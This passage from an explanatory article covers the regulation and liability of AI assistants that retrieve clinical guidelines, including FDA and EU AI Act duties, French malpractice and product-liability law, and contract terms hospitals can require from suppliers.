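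The FDA's 2026 guidance is more lenient than the previous version towards software that gives a single recommendation. The agency does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. But the number of appropriate options can depend on the guideline, as it does for patients whose blood pressure falls between the American and European thresholds. A developer who read only the American guideline could conclude in good faith that there was one appropriate option.

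### The European duty to check input data

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act puts duties on deployers as well as suppliers, but the strictest apply only to high-risk systems. Medical software is generally high-risk if it counts as a medical device and needs an outside body to assess it. Whether it meets these conditions depends largely on the purpose the manufacturer gives it. An assistant that reads a patient's record and recommends treatment would probably be high-risk, but one that only searches a library of guidelines might not be.

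The most relevant provision is Article 26(4), which requires deployers who control the input data of a high-risk system to ensure that the data are "relevant and sufficiently representative in view of the intended purpose". This duty does not apply yet, because the 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as emergency patient triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

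Whether a knowledge base counts as input data is an open question. Article 3 defines input data as data that a system receives or directly acquires and bases its output on. Retrieved passages fit this definition well, since the system fetches them for each question and writes its answer from them. On a narrower reading, input data means facts about the case at hand, such as a scan or a blood test, and the knowledge base is part of the system itself.

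Under the narrower reading, none of the Act's rules on data quality would apply directly to the documents that shape the answers. Article 10 requires suppliers to consider the geographical setting in which a system will operate, but it covers data for training, validation and testing, not a collection that the system only searches. Suppliers would still have general duties on risk and accuracy. The broader reading therefore seems better, at least for the passages that reach the model. No court has had to decide, because the duty is not yet in force.

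Even on the broader reading, a deployer is responsible only for what it controls. The hospital in Lille controls the protocols it uploads and whether the country filter is on, but it may not control a vendor's fixed collection. Deployers therefore have an incentive not to ask for the power to exclude sources, because having it would give them more responsibility for those sources. It would still be wise for the hospital to ask, since it has to treat its patients properly whether or not Article 26(4) applies.

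The words "intended purpose" matter just as much, because the supplier defines that purpose. A largely American collection may fairly represent the literature if the instructions describe a tool for "answering clinical questions from the medical literature", but a collection without the HAS guide would be hard to defend if they describe a tool for stroke care in French hospitals. A hospital can settle much of this before it signs the contract by having the supplier name the country and setting in the statement of purpose.

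Deployers of high-risk systems must also follow the supplier's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep any logs they control for at least six months. Under Article 25, a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the supplier's duties, which could apply to a hospital that adds local rules. A change that the supplier planned for in its original assessment generally doesn't count as substantial, so the supplier's documents should provide for a layer of local rules.

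### Who answers for harm in France

Courts generally judge clinicians by the standard of care where they practise. In France, Article L1142-1 of the Public Health Code makes health professionals and hospitals liable for harm caused by care only if they were at fault, with exceptions such as defective products. Article R4127-32 requires doctors to base care on *les données acquises de la science*, or established scientific knowledge. A court usually appoints a medical expert to advise whether the care met that standard.

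HAS guidance carries weight in that assessment. In its 2011 *Formindep* decision, the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, linked HAS recommendations to doctors' duty to follow established science. It held that people could therefore challenge the recommendations in court. It also ordered HAS to withdraw one on type 2 diabetes because HAS could not produce all the experts' declarations of interest.

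An assistant's recommendation would not by itself be a defence for a doctor who followed an American guideline. But the legal standard refers to scientific knowledge, which is not confined to French documents, so the guideline could be useful evidence. The doctor in Lille who ordered CT first would have a reasonable case, because the HAS advice to favour MRI leaves some discretion.

If a doctor gave thrombolysis 12 hours after the first symptoms and the patient then bled, the decision would be harder to defend because HAS describes a limit of 9 hours. The doctor would need to show that the scans and the current evidence justified treatment for that patient. A doctor who refused treatment at 12 hours could also face a claim, if the expert found that newer evidence supported treatment beyond the French limit. Either decision would be easier to defend if the assistant had shown both limits and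 the doctor had recorded a reason for choosing one.

The patient must also show that the fault caused harm. When it is uncertain whether better care would have helped, French courts can compensate the patient for a lost chance. If a disability is worth €400,000 in damages and the fault deprived the patient of a 15% chance of avoiding it, the award would be €60,000. If a preference for CT caused no delay and did not change treatment, the patient would receive no award.

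Lille's university hospital is public, so a patient would normally sue the hospital, not the doctor it employs. A doctor in private practice would usually be sued personally. In both cases, the patient's first claim is against those who used the system.

Patients may also be able to sue the supplier. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, but its recitals exclude information as such. The distinction goes back to *Krone*, a 2021 case about an Austrian newspaper that mistakenly advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader suffered a toxic skin reaction, but the EU's Court of Justice held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the fault lay in the advice it carried.

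An AI assistant combines software with advice. If a broken country filter sent an American threshold to a French doctor, the patient could argue that the software was defective. If the software worked as designed but the vendor had never bought a French guideline, the supplier could argue that the patient's complaint concerned the information rather than the software. The directive doesn't clearly settle the second case. It also compensates injured people, not hospitals, so a hospital that has paid a patient may have to rely on its contract to recover the money.

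### Terms worth putting in the contract

Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to require the 31 HTI-1 attributes in their purchase agreements and again with every model update. That would replace much of what HTI-5 removes, but an assistant that searches documents needs further terms:

| Term | What the supplier agrees to do |
|---|---|
| List of sources | Name every document with its issuing body, jurisdiction and date, and state which source prevails when they disagree |
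| Notice of changes | Give 30 days' notice before changing a guideline, the model or the search settings, and report urgent safety corrections the same day |
| Exclusion and override | Let the hospital block a source and put its own rules first, and provide for this in the regulatory documents |
| Access for testing | Provide a copy of the live system that shows the retrieved passages, and allow the hospital to share its results |
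| Records | Keep the passages and versions behind each answer for as long as a patient could bring a claim |
| Responsibility for harm | Reimburse the hospital for losses that follow from a breach of these terms |
| Exit | Give several months' notice of withdrawal and return the hospital's local rules in a usable format |

A supplier may resist the first term if its agreements with publishers are confidential. It could still list the documents without revealing what it paid for them. The last term would have helped European users of OpenEvidence, which withdrew from the EU and Britain in April 2026.

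The contract should make each party responsible for harm caused by what it controls. The supplier should pay if it replaced a French threshold with an American one without notice, and the hospital should pay if it switched off the country filter or wrote a faulty local rule. This clause divides the cost between them but does not stop a patient from suing either one. Standard terms often instead disclaim responsibility for the content and leave all clinical decisions to the user, so a hospital has to negotiate this point before it signs.

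Public buyers in Europe can start with the EU's model contractual clauses for AI, which procurement specialists updated in March 2025. The version for high-risk systems requires suppliers to consider the geographical setting when they choose data sets, and gives the buyer a right to audit. Its data terms follow Article 10 of the AI Act, so they don't clearly cover a collection that the system only searches, but a buyer could list the collection in the annex that describes the data sets. The clauses leave liability to the main contract, so a hospital that copied them unchanged would have no agreement on who pays for harm.

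A contract can also bring in a value judgment through how it pays the supplier. Medicare is testing AI-assisted approval of treatments in six states, and it pays the vendors partly from the savings on requests they deny. Nonalgorithmic describes records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation obtained through a lawsuit. They show that the AI approved 62% of requests in Texas, and that the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the rest. The clinicians therefore approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not. This doesn't prove that payment influenced the software, since a cautious system might be designed to send doubtful cases to people. Medicare could see the pattern only because it had records of both decisions. In the first three months, it sent compliance demands to four of the six vendors.

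Small hospitals will find these terms hardest to obtain. *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34* (Gayed, 2026) reports that, in HTI-5, HHS kept its privacy and security criteria after small and rural providers warned that they lacked the bargaining power to secure those features by contract. The same argument applies to disclosure of sources, which HHS now leaves to contracts. Hospitals could improve their bargaining position by buying jointly, with one shared list of required terms and a separate annex for each hospital's local rules.
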